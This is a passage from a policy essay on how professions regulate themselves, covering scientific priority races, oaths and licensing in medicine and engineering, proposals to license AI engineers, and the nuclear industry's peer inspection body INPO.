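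Hill and Stein therefore also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them, at random, that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing. These researchers expected to submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 for those told they probably had no rival. They also planned slightly fewer checks, a drop of 3.4 percent overall and 5 to 10 percent for repeating or adding experiments. Researchers in most of the other fields in a larger survey gave similar answers. The answers are about imaginary projects and come from the minority who replied, but because competition was assigned at random, the results can't be explained by differences between researchers who face competition and those who don't.

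Together, these findings are better evidence about real races than the experiment in which pairs of players ran imaginary technology companies, because they come from professionals with careers at stake. The effect was also large enough to matter for drug design. Designing a drug to fit a protein usually requires a detailed structure, and about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a common threshold for detail.

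Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with a new crystal, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. At $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The top figure counts every repeated structure, including some that scientists may have had other reasons to solve again. Still, a poor structure can be fixed for money, which isn't true of every product that companies race to release.

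Structural biologists once had a way to stop these races. A scientist who had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and others would usually leave the structure to that scientist. This kept competition in the uncertain early stage, where it helps to have several teams trying, and removed it from the later stage, where care matters most. Only disapproval enforced the custom, so it depended on a community small enough for disapproval to matter. It broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

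### The Bermuda rules

The priority rule rewards researchers for publishing a finding, but they can still withhold the underlying data while they write. Structural biologists used to withhold theirs even after publishing. In 1998 the US National Institutes of Health and the journals *Nature* and *Science* began requiring researchers to deposit their structures before publication, and other journals soon followed.

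At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, agreed that laboratories would release stretches of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours, rather than hold them until a paper was ready. The main funders, including the National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust, made rapid release a condition of their grants. Sequencing centres needed those grants to keep operating, so they had a financial reason to release their data whatever their directors thought about sharing.

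The rules did not bind anyone who could raise money elsewhere. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter became head of a new company, Celera, which planned to sequence the genome faster than the public project and sell access to its database. Celera was a free rider, because it could download the public project's data every day and add it to its own, while the public project had no such access to Celera's data.

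Because of the rivalry, the public project brought forward its deadlines and decided to produce a rough draft first. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public draft still had about 150,000 gaps, and the project wasn't finished until 2003. In this case an early draft was probably worth having, because later work could build on it.

The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes already in the public domain. She found in 2013 that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Yet the restrictions lasted only until the public project sequenced the same genes, which took two years at most.

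Immediate release also created a problem of credit, because someone else could write the first paper about data that a laboratory had published overnight. In 2003, participants at a meeting in Fort Lauderdale asked users of such data to let its producers publish the first overall analysis. This arrangement was much like the old custom among crystallographers and depended just as much on voluntary courtesy.

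### Rewarding care

Reformers have since tried to give researchers credit for careful work as well as for being first. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to hold it against a paper that a rival published the same finding shortly before. This reduces the penalty for coming second, so researchers have less reason to rush.

Other journals have rewarded sharing with esteem. In 2014 *Psychological Science* began putting a badge on articles whose authors shared their data. The proportion reporting open data rose from under 3 percent to 39 percent by early 2015, while the proportion at similar journals stayed low. But the badge may have attracted authors who already liked sharing. When *BMJ Open* offered a badge to a randomly chosen half of 160 papers, researchers shared data for two papers in each half. These results are consistent with a modest effect, but not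 with one as large as the rise at *Psychological Science*.

Requirements have worked better than badges, at least when somebody checks that they are met. In a 2022 study, researchers requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that had promised to share it on request, and got it for about 7 percent. Before the journal *Management Science* began requiring data and code in 2019, only 12 percent of its articles came with them, and reviewers could reproduce the results of a little over half of those. Afterwards, they could reproduce the results of 68 percent of all the articles they examined. Some researchers with something to hide may have gone to other journals, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

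In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan of a study and promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the authors follow the plan. Authors therefore can't improve their chance of publication by manipulating the data to get an exciting result. The psychologist Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of registered reports. Authors choose whether to use the format, however, and they may choose it for their riskier ideas, which could explain part of the difference.

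Researchers still get little credit for repeating other people's studies. The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, offers them co-authorship of large joint papers, so they at least get the usual form of academic credit. Many have volunteered, but it is still unclear whether an ordinary researcher with a career to build will spend much time on replication.

### Findings that should stay secret

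The priority rule works worst when publishing a discovery would be dangerous. A researcher who withholds it loses the credit, and protects nobody if a rival publishes anyway. Merton's norms also make no exception for good reasons to withhold, since the scientific community condemns suppression "even though it serves no ulterior motive".

Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939. Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published, and the American groups then published their own results. Those willing to keep quiet were in an assurance game, in which each prefers to stay quiet only if the others do, so one team's refusal was enough to end their silence.

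A second attempt in 1940 worked better among American physicists. Gregory Breit, a physicist on the National Research Council, persuaded journals to send sensitive papers to a committee that could delay publication. The journals recorded the date each paper arrived, so authors could keep their claim to priority while the paper stayed secret. Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted their report on the discovery of plutonium in January 1941, and it came out in 1946 with the original date.

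## Medicine and engineering: oaths, codes and licences

Scientists give credit for work they can judge, but patients usually can't judge their doctor's work, and office workers can't check the structural calculations for their building. Medicine and engineering deal with this through a bargain with the public. The law reserves certain work for qualified members and leaves much of the rule-making and discipline to the professions. In return, members promise to put patients, clients and public safety ahead of their own income.

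In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why patients need such a promise. They can't try an operation before buying it, and few people have the same serious illness often enough to learn from experience. Insurance that paid out whenever a treatment failed would make the doctor's honesty matter less, but nobody sells it. So patients are partly buying the doctor's commitment to do the best for them, which they have to take on trust.

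Arrow thought this was why doctors avoided behaving like salespeople. In 1963 American doctors hardly advertised or competed openly on price, and people expected them to give advice without regard to their own income. But sellers who agree not to advertise or undercut each other also closely resemble a cartel.

### Protecting patients or protecting incomes

Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets had argued that limits on entry explained doctors' high incomes. Arrow accepted that licensing restricts supply, raises costs and benefits existing doctors. But he doubted that doctors could have obtained such laws without public support, and he attributed that support to patients' uncertainty about quality. He also noted that licensing stops cheaper, less trained people from doing simple jobs. He credited the economist Reuben Kessel with the point that a licence guarantees that a doctor was trained, but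 not that the doctor has kept up since.

Critics of licensing seem to be right about many occupations. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) studied occupations that some states license and others don't. It estimated that licensing destroys about 12 percent of the total benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, but the extra amount offset only 80 percent of the rise in price. As the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* points out, this method reveals little about medicine or law because every state licenses them.

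Medicine looks better in historical studies. Many American medical schools closed around the time of the 1910 Flexner Report, which condemned the training at most of them. Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality*, found that closures within 300 miles of a county reduced its doctors per person by 4 percent. Yet infant mortality fell by 8 percent and mortality among everyone else by 4 percent, which suggests that badly trained doctors had been doing harm.

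But stricter licensing isn't always better. In *Physicians' Occupational Licensing and the Quantity-Quality Trade-Off*, Atal, Larroucau and colleagues (2025) found that patients in Chile's hospitals did better when many foreign doctors moved there, but worse when their doctors had lower scores on the licensing exam. The right pass mark therefore depends on how short of doctors a country is.

All this evidence is about competence. A licence could keep out bad surgeons without making the good ones any less selfish.

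### What each part of a profession does

Training and licensing determine who can join the profession. Medical schools select their students and fail some of them, and the licence keeps everyone else out of the market. The code defines misconduct, so colleagues know what to condemn and tribunals know what to punish. Doctors who turn down a kickback also have the reassurance that their competitors have promised, under the same code, to do likewise. The oath relies on new members' conscience and their desire for esteem, since they usually swear it in front of their teachers and classmates. Tribunals can impose sanctions, up to loss of the licence.

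These parts depend on each other, and the high incomes that critics complain about help make the threat of losing a licence effective. Suppose a doctor earns $100,000 a year more than she could in any other job and has 20 years left to work. Losing her licence would cost her $2 million, ignoring interest. A fraud that brought her $20,000 would lose her money on average if the chance of losing her licence exceeded 1 percent. If anybody could practise medicine, expulsion would cost her very little, so the threat of it would do little to deter her.

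A scandal can also make the public lose trust in all of a profession's members, so once misconduct has happened, they have a reason to keep it quiet.

### Reporting a colleague

Colleagues are often the first to notice that a doctor is drunk or incompetent. In *Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, DesRoches, Rao and colleagues surveyed 1,891 American physicians in 2009 about reporting such colleagues. Only 64 percent completely agreed that doctors should report every colleague who is significantly impaired or incompetent. In the previous three years, 17 percent had known of such a colleague in their workplace, and two thirds of those physicians had reported the most recent case.

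Of the doctors who had known of a case, 19 percent said they had at some point kept quiet because they thought someone else was taking care of it, which is free riding, or at least an innocent version of it. Another 15 percent kept quiet because they thought nothing would happen as a result of speaking up, and 12 percent because they feared retribution.

Reporting also varied with where doctors worked and trained. In hospitals, 76 percent of those who knew of a case had reported it, compared with 44 percent in practices of one or two doctors. The rate was 73 percent among graduates of American medical schools and 45 percent among graduates of foreign schools. Perhaps reporting is easier in hospitals, and doctors in less secure positions have more to lose, but the survey can't confirm either explanation.

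These figures may make doctors look better than they are, because they rely on doctors' own accounts and about a third of those approached didn't reply. But a commentary in NEJM Clinician pointed out that incompetence is often a matter of degree, so some doctors who didn't report a colleague may have been honestly unsure. Even so, a two-thirds chance of being reported would be a powerful deterrent if reports reliably led to bad doctors losing their licences.

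The state medical boards that license American doctors often don't act when a hospital disciplines one. In 2011 the consumer group Public Citizen examined the records of 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their right to treat patients there, and found that the boards had taken no action against 55 percent of them. The hospitals had already identified these doctors, so ignorance is a poor excuse for most of the boards' inaction.

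Some misconduct also seems to come from who joins the profession. The physician Maxine Papadakis and colleagues reported in 2005 that 39 percent of doctors disciplined by state boards had behaved unprofessionally as medical students, compared with 19 percent of similar graduates. Training and an oath evidently hadn't reformed all of them. But most of the disciplined doctors had no such record, so stricter selection would have caught only a minority.

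### What an oath adds

Administering an oath costs almost nothing, so even a small effect would be worthwhile. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, asked 129 people in Strasbourg to earn money in a sorting task and then declare their income. Participants paid 35 percent of their declared income to a wildlife charity and faced no penalty for lying. Before the task, the researchers invited about half of them to sign an oath to tell the truth. All but one signed, so self-selection can't explain the results.

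The oath raised the average share of income declared from 49 to 63 percent. The proportion of people who declared everything rose from 25 to 50 percent, while the proportion who declared less than a tenth barely changed, from 21 to 17 percent. Jacquemet and colleagues concluded that an oath makes waverers honest but does not change committed liars.

If so, oaths would fail with the people a profession most needs to influence. But an experiment with 129 people could easily miss a moderate effect on the worst liars. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* found that an oath made online workers less likely to tell the biggest lie available, though it barely reduced shirking.

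A much larger experiment also suggests that some committed liars respond. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, using a similar game in which the tax went to the Red Cross. These are the results for some of them:

| Oath | Average share of income declared | People who lied | People who declared nothing |
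|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | 9.4% |
| To "provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% | 8.4% |
| The same, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | 7.2% |
| The same, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% | 9.5% |
| The same, acknowledging that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| To be honest "when reporting my final income" | 89.7% | 18.5% | 4.8% |

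Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect. Across all 21, about 7 percent of people who took an oath declared nothing, compared with 9.4 percent of those who took none. Oaths that named the exact act worked best, and swearing on one's honour added nothing to a plain promise. *Truth-telling under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019), which reports an earlier experiment, likewise found that an oath halved lying when the instructions explicitly called it lying, and had less effect when they used neutral language. Professional oaths tend to be grand and general, and might work better if they named specific acts.

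Professional oaths also come at the wrong time, since doctors typically swear at graduation and then practise for decades. In the experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues, people who took an oath just before declaring their income declared 87.4 percent of it on average, while those who took it before the sorting task declared 85.0 percent. Nearly half of the gain from the oath was lost within a single short session.

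An oath's effect also depends on the kind of lie. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, had French business students play a game and found that an oath cut lying by 70 percent when the lie would hurt the other player. When the lie would benefit both players, the drop was only 14 percent and could have been due to chance. Professionals are often in situations where a lie would benefit both the firm and its client but harm a third party. The game had no such third party, so it is unclear how well an oath would protect one.

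All these experiments involved small sums, and Zickfeld and colleagues note that field studies of tax, exams and insurance have found mixed effects or none. An oath is probably worth adding to a system that already has penalties, if the oath names specific acts and people repeat it when they face temptation.

### Bankers under oath

Belonging to an occupation doesn't necessarily make people more honest. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (*Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, 2014) asked employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Those who had first answered questions about their job reported winning 58 percent of their tosses, compared with 52 percent for those who had answered questions about other topics. Thinking about work had no such effect on people from other industries. The researchers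 attributed the bankers' dishonesty to the culture of banking and suggested, among other remedies, a bankers' oath.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, tried to repeat the experiment and found no significant effect. They had approached 27 financial institutions, but only two commercial banks took part. Rahwan and colleagues suspected that only banks with a sound culture had agreed, and Cohn and colleagues made a similar point in reply. This selection effect leaves open whether the original result was due to chance or specific to one bank.

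Since 2015, all employees of Dutch banks have had to swear or affirm that they will act with integrity and put customers' interests first. An independent disciplinary body can fine them up to €25,000 or ban them from working in banking for up to three years. These penalties make the Dutch system more like a medical licence than an oath taken in a laboratory experiment.

It is hard to tell whether the Dutch bankers' oath works. The oath is compulsory, so there is no group of similar bankers who never took it, and banks were changing in many other ways after the financial crisis. Even a clear fall in misconduct wouldn't show whether the oath or the threat of a ban had caused it.

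### The Citicorp tower

The best-known story of an engineer who put the public first is about William LeMessurier, who designed the structure of the 59-storey Citicorp tower in Manhattan. A church occupied one corner of the site, so he stood the tower on tall columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) describes how a student's question in June 1978, a year after the tower was finished, led LeMessurier to recheck his calculations.

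He calculated the effect of diagonal winds, which the city's building code did not require, and found that they raised the forces in some of the main braces by 40 percent. This would have been tolerable if the joints had been welded as he had planned, but his office had approved a cheaper design with bolts. Just before hurricane season, he worked out that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down could be expected about once every 16 years if a power cut disabled the device that damped its swaying.

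LeMessurier expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace if he spoke up, and he briefly considered suicide. Instead he told his insurers, the architect and then Citicorp's executives, who immediately agreed to repairs. For weeks, welders worked through the night to attach steel plates over the joints, while forecasters watched the weather and officials drew up an evacuation plan. Hurricane Ella approached in early September but turned out to sea.

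He fared surprisingly well. His insurers paid Citicorp $2 million, which was less than the repairs had cost, and later lowered his premium because he had saved them from a far bigger claim. After the story came out, he became a hero of engineering ethics courses. He couldn't have counted on any of this in 1978, so these rewards don't explain his decision. But a collapse would have ruined him, so even a selfish engineer would have had a strong reason to speak up.

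The secrecy is harder to defend. 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity* reports that nobody told the people who worked in the building, and a newspaper strike helped keep the story out of the press. The architect Eugene Kremer, in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, criticized the misleading public statements and the failure to warn the people at risk. He also objected that other engineers had no chance to learn from the mistake for 17 years. A newer book by Michael Greenburg describes less flattering motives. According to the trade magazine ENR, this account takes away some but not all of LeMessurier's credit.

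Citicorp and its advisers were deciding how much risk other people should run. They may have feared a panic, and they had forecasters and a plan. But everyone who knew about the danger also had a reputation or an investment to protect, so they were badly placed to judge whether secrecy was in the public interest.

### When the employer decides

Unlike LeMessurier, who owned his firm and could go straight to the client, Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues were employees of Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. As engineers there, they knew that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints worked poorly in the cold. On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, they recommended a delay, and at first their company backed them.

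NASA officials objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and four managers approved the launch without the engineers' agreement. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to please a major customer.

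Boisjoly gave evidence to the commission and was then shunned at work. He left the company, and in 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award. His employer and workmates had far more power over his daily life than the profession that honoured him.

A code could have helped only if it had changed what the managers could do. The philosopher Michael Davis argued in 1991 that a code of ethics is a convention among professionals, which protects each of them from pressure to cut corners because the others have agreed to resist it too. It is a conditional commitment, in which each professional agrees to resist if the others do. Without one, an engineer who refuses may lose the job to someone willing to sign. If a manager can ask ten engineers for a signature, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, there is a 65 percent chance that at least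 one will sign.

The commitment also needs legal force. A city can refuse a building permit unless a licensed engineer has signed the plans, so the owner can't just overrule the engineer. No law required Boisjoly or any other licensed engineer to sign off on a shuttle launch, and most American states don't require a licence for engineers who work for manufacturers. A code can help employees who don't make the decisions if their employer needs the signature of a member of the profession, the profession punishes members who sign when they shouldn't, and the law protects those who refuse.

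### A licence for AI engineers

Several organizations now want to extend the professional model to AI. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, Schneier (2024) highlighted law professor Chinmayi Sharma's proposal to require engineers to hold a licence before building commercial AI products. The engineers would also develop technical standards and police themselves, which Sharma hopes would take control over design away from companies. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants anyone who designs, deploys or oversees AI that directly affects public safety to meet the standards for an engineering licence.

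British proposals are milder. BCS, the country's chartered institute for computing, argued in June 2025 that AI professionals should be on a professional register, according to the Engineering Council's *Engage newsletter* (2026). In September 2025 the British government published a plan for an AI assurance profession, whose members would check AI systems rather than build them. According to BCS, these professionals would follow a code of ethics, and a consortium of professional bodies, civil society and industry would work out how to register and certify them.

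One objection to licensing AI engineers is that nobody yet knows what a competent one should do to make a powerful system safe. A tribunal can compare a surgeon's work with accepted practice, but AI engineering has less accepted practice to compare against. The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing software engineers on similar grounds in 2000, arguing that it was premature and wouldn't make software reliable. The objection has some force, though medicine began licensing doctors when many treatments were useless. A licence could at least cover duties that are already clear, such as reporting test results honestly.

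Economists' usual objection to licensing also applies here, since a licence would shrink the supply of engineers and raise their pay, and large companies could bear the cost more easily than small ones. Requiring licences only for work on the most dangerous systems would limit this damage.

A voluntary register would avoid it altogether, but few people may join. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. Hardly any employers or customers required the licence, so engineers had little to gain from it. The people who join a voluntary scheme may well be those who were already careful.

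The objection from *Challenger* seems more serious to me-too proposals of this kind, because executives, not engineers, decide when to release an AI system.

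## Nuclear power: operators who inspect and rank each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an organization of American nuclear power companies, puts pressure on executives as well as engineers. It sends teams of engineers, many from other companies, to inspect each plant. It then grades the plant and reads out the grade to the industry's chief executives.

US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident had only minor health effects, but the reaction to it helped stop the industry from expanding for more than three decades. A presidential commission called for stricter federal rules and also told the industry to police itself. By then the companies believed that one more accident anywhere could ruin them all. Joseph Rees named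 his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament, and he judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

One plant's safety can therefore be worth a lot of money to the other companies. Suppose an accident at one plant would cost each of 25 other companies $2 billion, because the government would close their reactors too. If outside inspection cuts the yearly chance of that accident from 1 percent to half a percent, it is worth $10 million a year to each of those companies, or $250 million a year in total. The plant's owner, counting only its own losses, might decide the improvement wasn't worth the expense. Each company would still rather let the others pay for the inspectors, so INPO charges every member dues based on its number of sites and reactors.

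The Price-Anderson Act also requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident does more damage than private liability insurance covers. That insurance covers only $500 million per policy, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), a proposal for a supervised self-regulatory body for AI. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that INPO exists because the Act made the plants each other's insurers. But in 1979 an owner's contribution was capped at $5 million per reactor, so the fear of losing the plants altogether was probably a stronger motive.

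### From inspection to insurance

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. In 2010 a typical team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies just for that visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing their report. INPO matches industry salaries, which government inspectorates often can't do, and the borrowed engineers take useful ideas back to their employers.

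INPO and its members write standards that often go beyond the law, and the inspectors judge how close the plant comes to them rather than working through a checklist of legal requirements. For example, they watch operators handle simulated emergencies and look at whether managers are honest with themselves about problems. INPO also shares useful lessons with other plants, without naming the plant where they arose.

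The plant's chief executive gets a private report and a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). INPO began these overall assessments in 1983, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In 2010 about 40 percent of plants had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president meets the chief executives without their staff and reads out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it immediately. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with the top grade, a 1. One former nuclear executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. These esteem incentives should work unusually well because the executives understand the grades and know one another. Other executives may also lend a struggling plant some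 of their experts.

INPO has no legal power to fine a company or close a plant. If a company doesn't respond, INPO's president takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which it had never done as of 2007.

Suspension from INPO would hurt a company by affecting its insurance. The companies insure their plants against damage and lost output with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer whose customers share its losses. The insurer reads INPO's reports and charges less for plants with top grades, so companies still gain by being careful. It also requires them to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight. The chemical industry's voluntary safety programme began with no comparable threat.

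The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up this system and can close a plant. INPO has to make sure the NRC is told about any defect the law requires a company to report. It also tells the NRC about any serious problems it finds at a particular plant.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs after INPO condemned their management in 1988, and the industry took this as proof of INPO's power. But it had taken INPO years to get that far, as its president, Zack Pate, recounted in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

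INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and warned the company's leaders about weak supervision. A year later they gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, sent a team to check on progress, and met him privately. In October 1986, inspectors returned ahead of schedule, found some improvement, and raised the grade to 4.

The plant kept running for more than two years after INPO had identified the problem and told the right people. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional, and the engineers found operators asleep on duty. They told the company's management, which didn't fix the problem, so they told the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

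Even then, the company was slow to change. It asked INPO to form a panel of industry advisers, but sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel. In August, Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another 5. When INPO's team presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganized.

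In December, after some resistance, the company let INPO see records of interviews with people who had worked at the plant. The interviewees described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep. In a letter of January 1988, Pate pointed out that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked the chief executive to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC.

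Those recipients could cost the company money or keep its reactors closed, so Pate's criticism had far more force than it did in 1985. The episode is good evidence that INPO could help remove bad managers once a plant was in trouble with the regulator, but much weaker evidence that peer pressure alone could make stubborn managers act.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

American plants have become much safer and more reliable since 1980. The first three rows of this table come from INPO's 2007 report, and the rest come from an NRC staff paper, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026).

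| Measure | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | early 1980s and 2007 | from 63% to over 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | early 1980s and 2007 | from 6 to none at most plants |
| Workers' total radiation dose | 1980s and 2007 | down to about a seventh |
| Events that raised the risk of reactor damage | 2000 to 2024 | down about 60% |
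| Emergency shutdowns, all plants | 2000–2004 and since 2020 | down by about half |
| More serious safety findings by NRC inspectors | 2000–2014 and since 2015 | down about 70% |

These trends are unlikely to be a selection effect, because every company operating a commercial nuclear plant has belonged to INPO since it was founded. Closures could still improve the average if the worst plants were the ones that closed. The NRC's staff checked for this in the figures since 2000, a period in which 13 reactors closed, and found essentially the same trends per operating reactor.

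Universal membership also leaves no American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island. Most such outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment and makes a serious accident more likely. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators were gaining experience every year, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate INPO's effect from these other influences.

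Financial incentives are another possible cause. From the late 1990s, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. She found that safety had improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. A producer that sells power at market prices loses revenue whenever a reactor stops, so its managers gain by avoiding incidents, as Hausman points out.

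Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected data and method problems in this kind of research and found a much smaller and less significant effect. Safety still doesn't appear to have declined under private owners, but the evidence that they improved it is weak. Competition also can't explain the earlier gains that David and colleagues found, because those came before the sales. And since INPO inspected both groups of reactors, comparing them can't measure INPO's effect.

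The most direct attempt to estimate that effect seems to be a 1998 model by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the model showed INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But any such model depends on what its builders assume would have happened without INPO. The NRC's staff credit the gains since 2000 to many factors, including plant modifications, better maintenance and extra backup equipment. INPO may have encouraged some of these, but nobody has measured how much.

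Even INPO's head of strategy, Jeff Place, gives the companies' own staff most of the credit for the improvement in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO probably sped up improvement, because it spread good practice and made it hard for an executive to ignore a bad plant, but how much it contributed is unknown.

Much of what INPO asked for also paid for itself. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's 2007 budget was less than $800,000 per reactor, so preventing one shutdown could cover a reactor's dues for several years, even allowing for inflation. Members therefore had less reason to free ride than the players in the four-player game.

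### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure water. The damage had built up over several years, while INPO regularly evaluated the plant and the NRC had inspectors stationed there.

Safety and profit had conflicted. The NRC had wanted plants at high risk of cracks in this area to inspect for them by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002. Measures such as output and emergency shutdowns don't reveal this kind of danger, because a plant that puts off an inspection can look very reliable until something breaks.

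INPO called the discovery a defining moment and blamed the corrosion partly on a weak safety culture. It had managers at every American plant study the case, and in 2003 it began special visits to look for similar corrosion. The industry learned quickly from its mistake, but inspections should have caught the problem much earlier.

INPO's grades and reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check how often it misses problems or whether low grades predict accidents. INPO and its members defend the secrecy as part of the bargain, and staff are probably more candid with inspectors when their answers won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The NRC can read reports at the plants, but people who live near a plant graded 4 aren't told. INPO says the number of plants graded 1 or 2 has stayed fairly constant because its standards have risen along with performance, but the public can't verify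 that explanation. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

### Less federal inspection

The NRC, the government regulator that backs up INPO, is now reducing its oversight. On March 25, 2026, it voted for a smaller inspection programme. Its fact sheet *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says this will cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, counting earlier cuts and proposed cuts to security inspections. A typical site with two reactors had been getting about 2,000 hours a year. In April the commissioners also decided that the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' security and that plants will run them by 2028 while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security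 programs* (2026).

The NRC defends the cuts by pointing to the industry's record. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the agency put 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025. It will keep at least two inspectors stationed at each plant. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, also has great confidence in INPO, whose reviews he described to Camacho as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

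But the plants achieved this record under both INPO and a strict regulator, so it doesn't show how they would perform with less regulation. The NRC's staff concede that they can't calculate exactly how many inspection hours are enough. They also recommended spending less time checking for boric acid corrosion, the hazard at Davis-Besse. An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed, but the employee didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident (*Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another meltdown*).

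The regulator's independence is also in doubt. President Trump's executive orders have given the White House power to review reactor safety rules, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Nilsen that they have "essentially broken" the NRC's independence. Executive Order 14300 also requires the NRC to rewrite its rules. The agency proposed eight of them in July and August 2026 alone, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. If a company ignored INPO today as Philadelphia Electric did in the 1980s, INPO would need a regulator willing to shut the plant.

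### Newcomers

INPO began in unusually favourable conditions. It had so few members that their chief executives could fit in one room and got to know each other. Most of them had local monopolies and regulated prices, so helping another company didn't mean losing customers to it. Their plants stayed in one place and used only a few designs, which made performance easy to compare. They also all expected to suffer from the next accident.

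Members kept sharing safety information after some electricity markets opened to competition, and they agreed not to use it for commercial advantage. By then, though, they had worked together for about twenty years, and the insurer still expected them to remain members.

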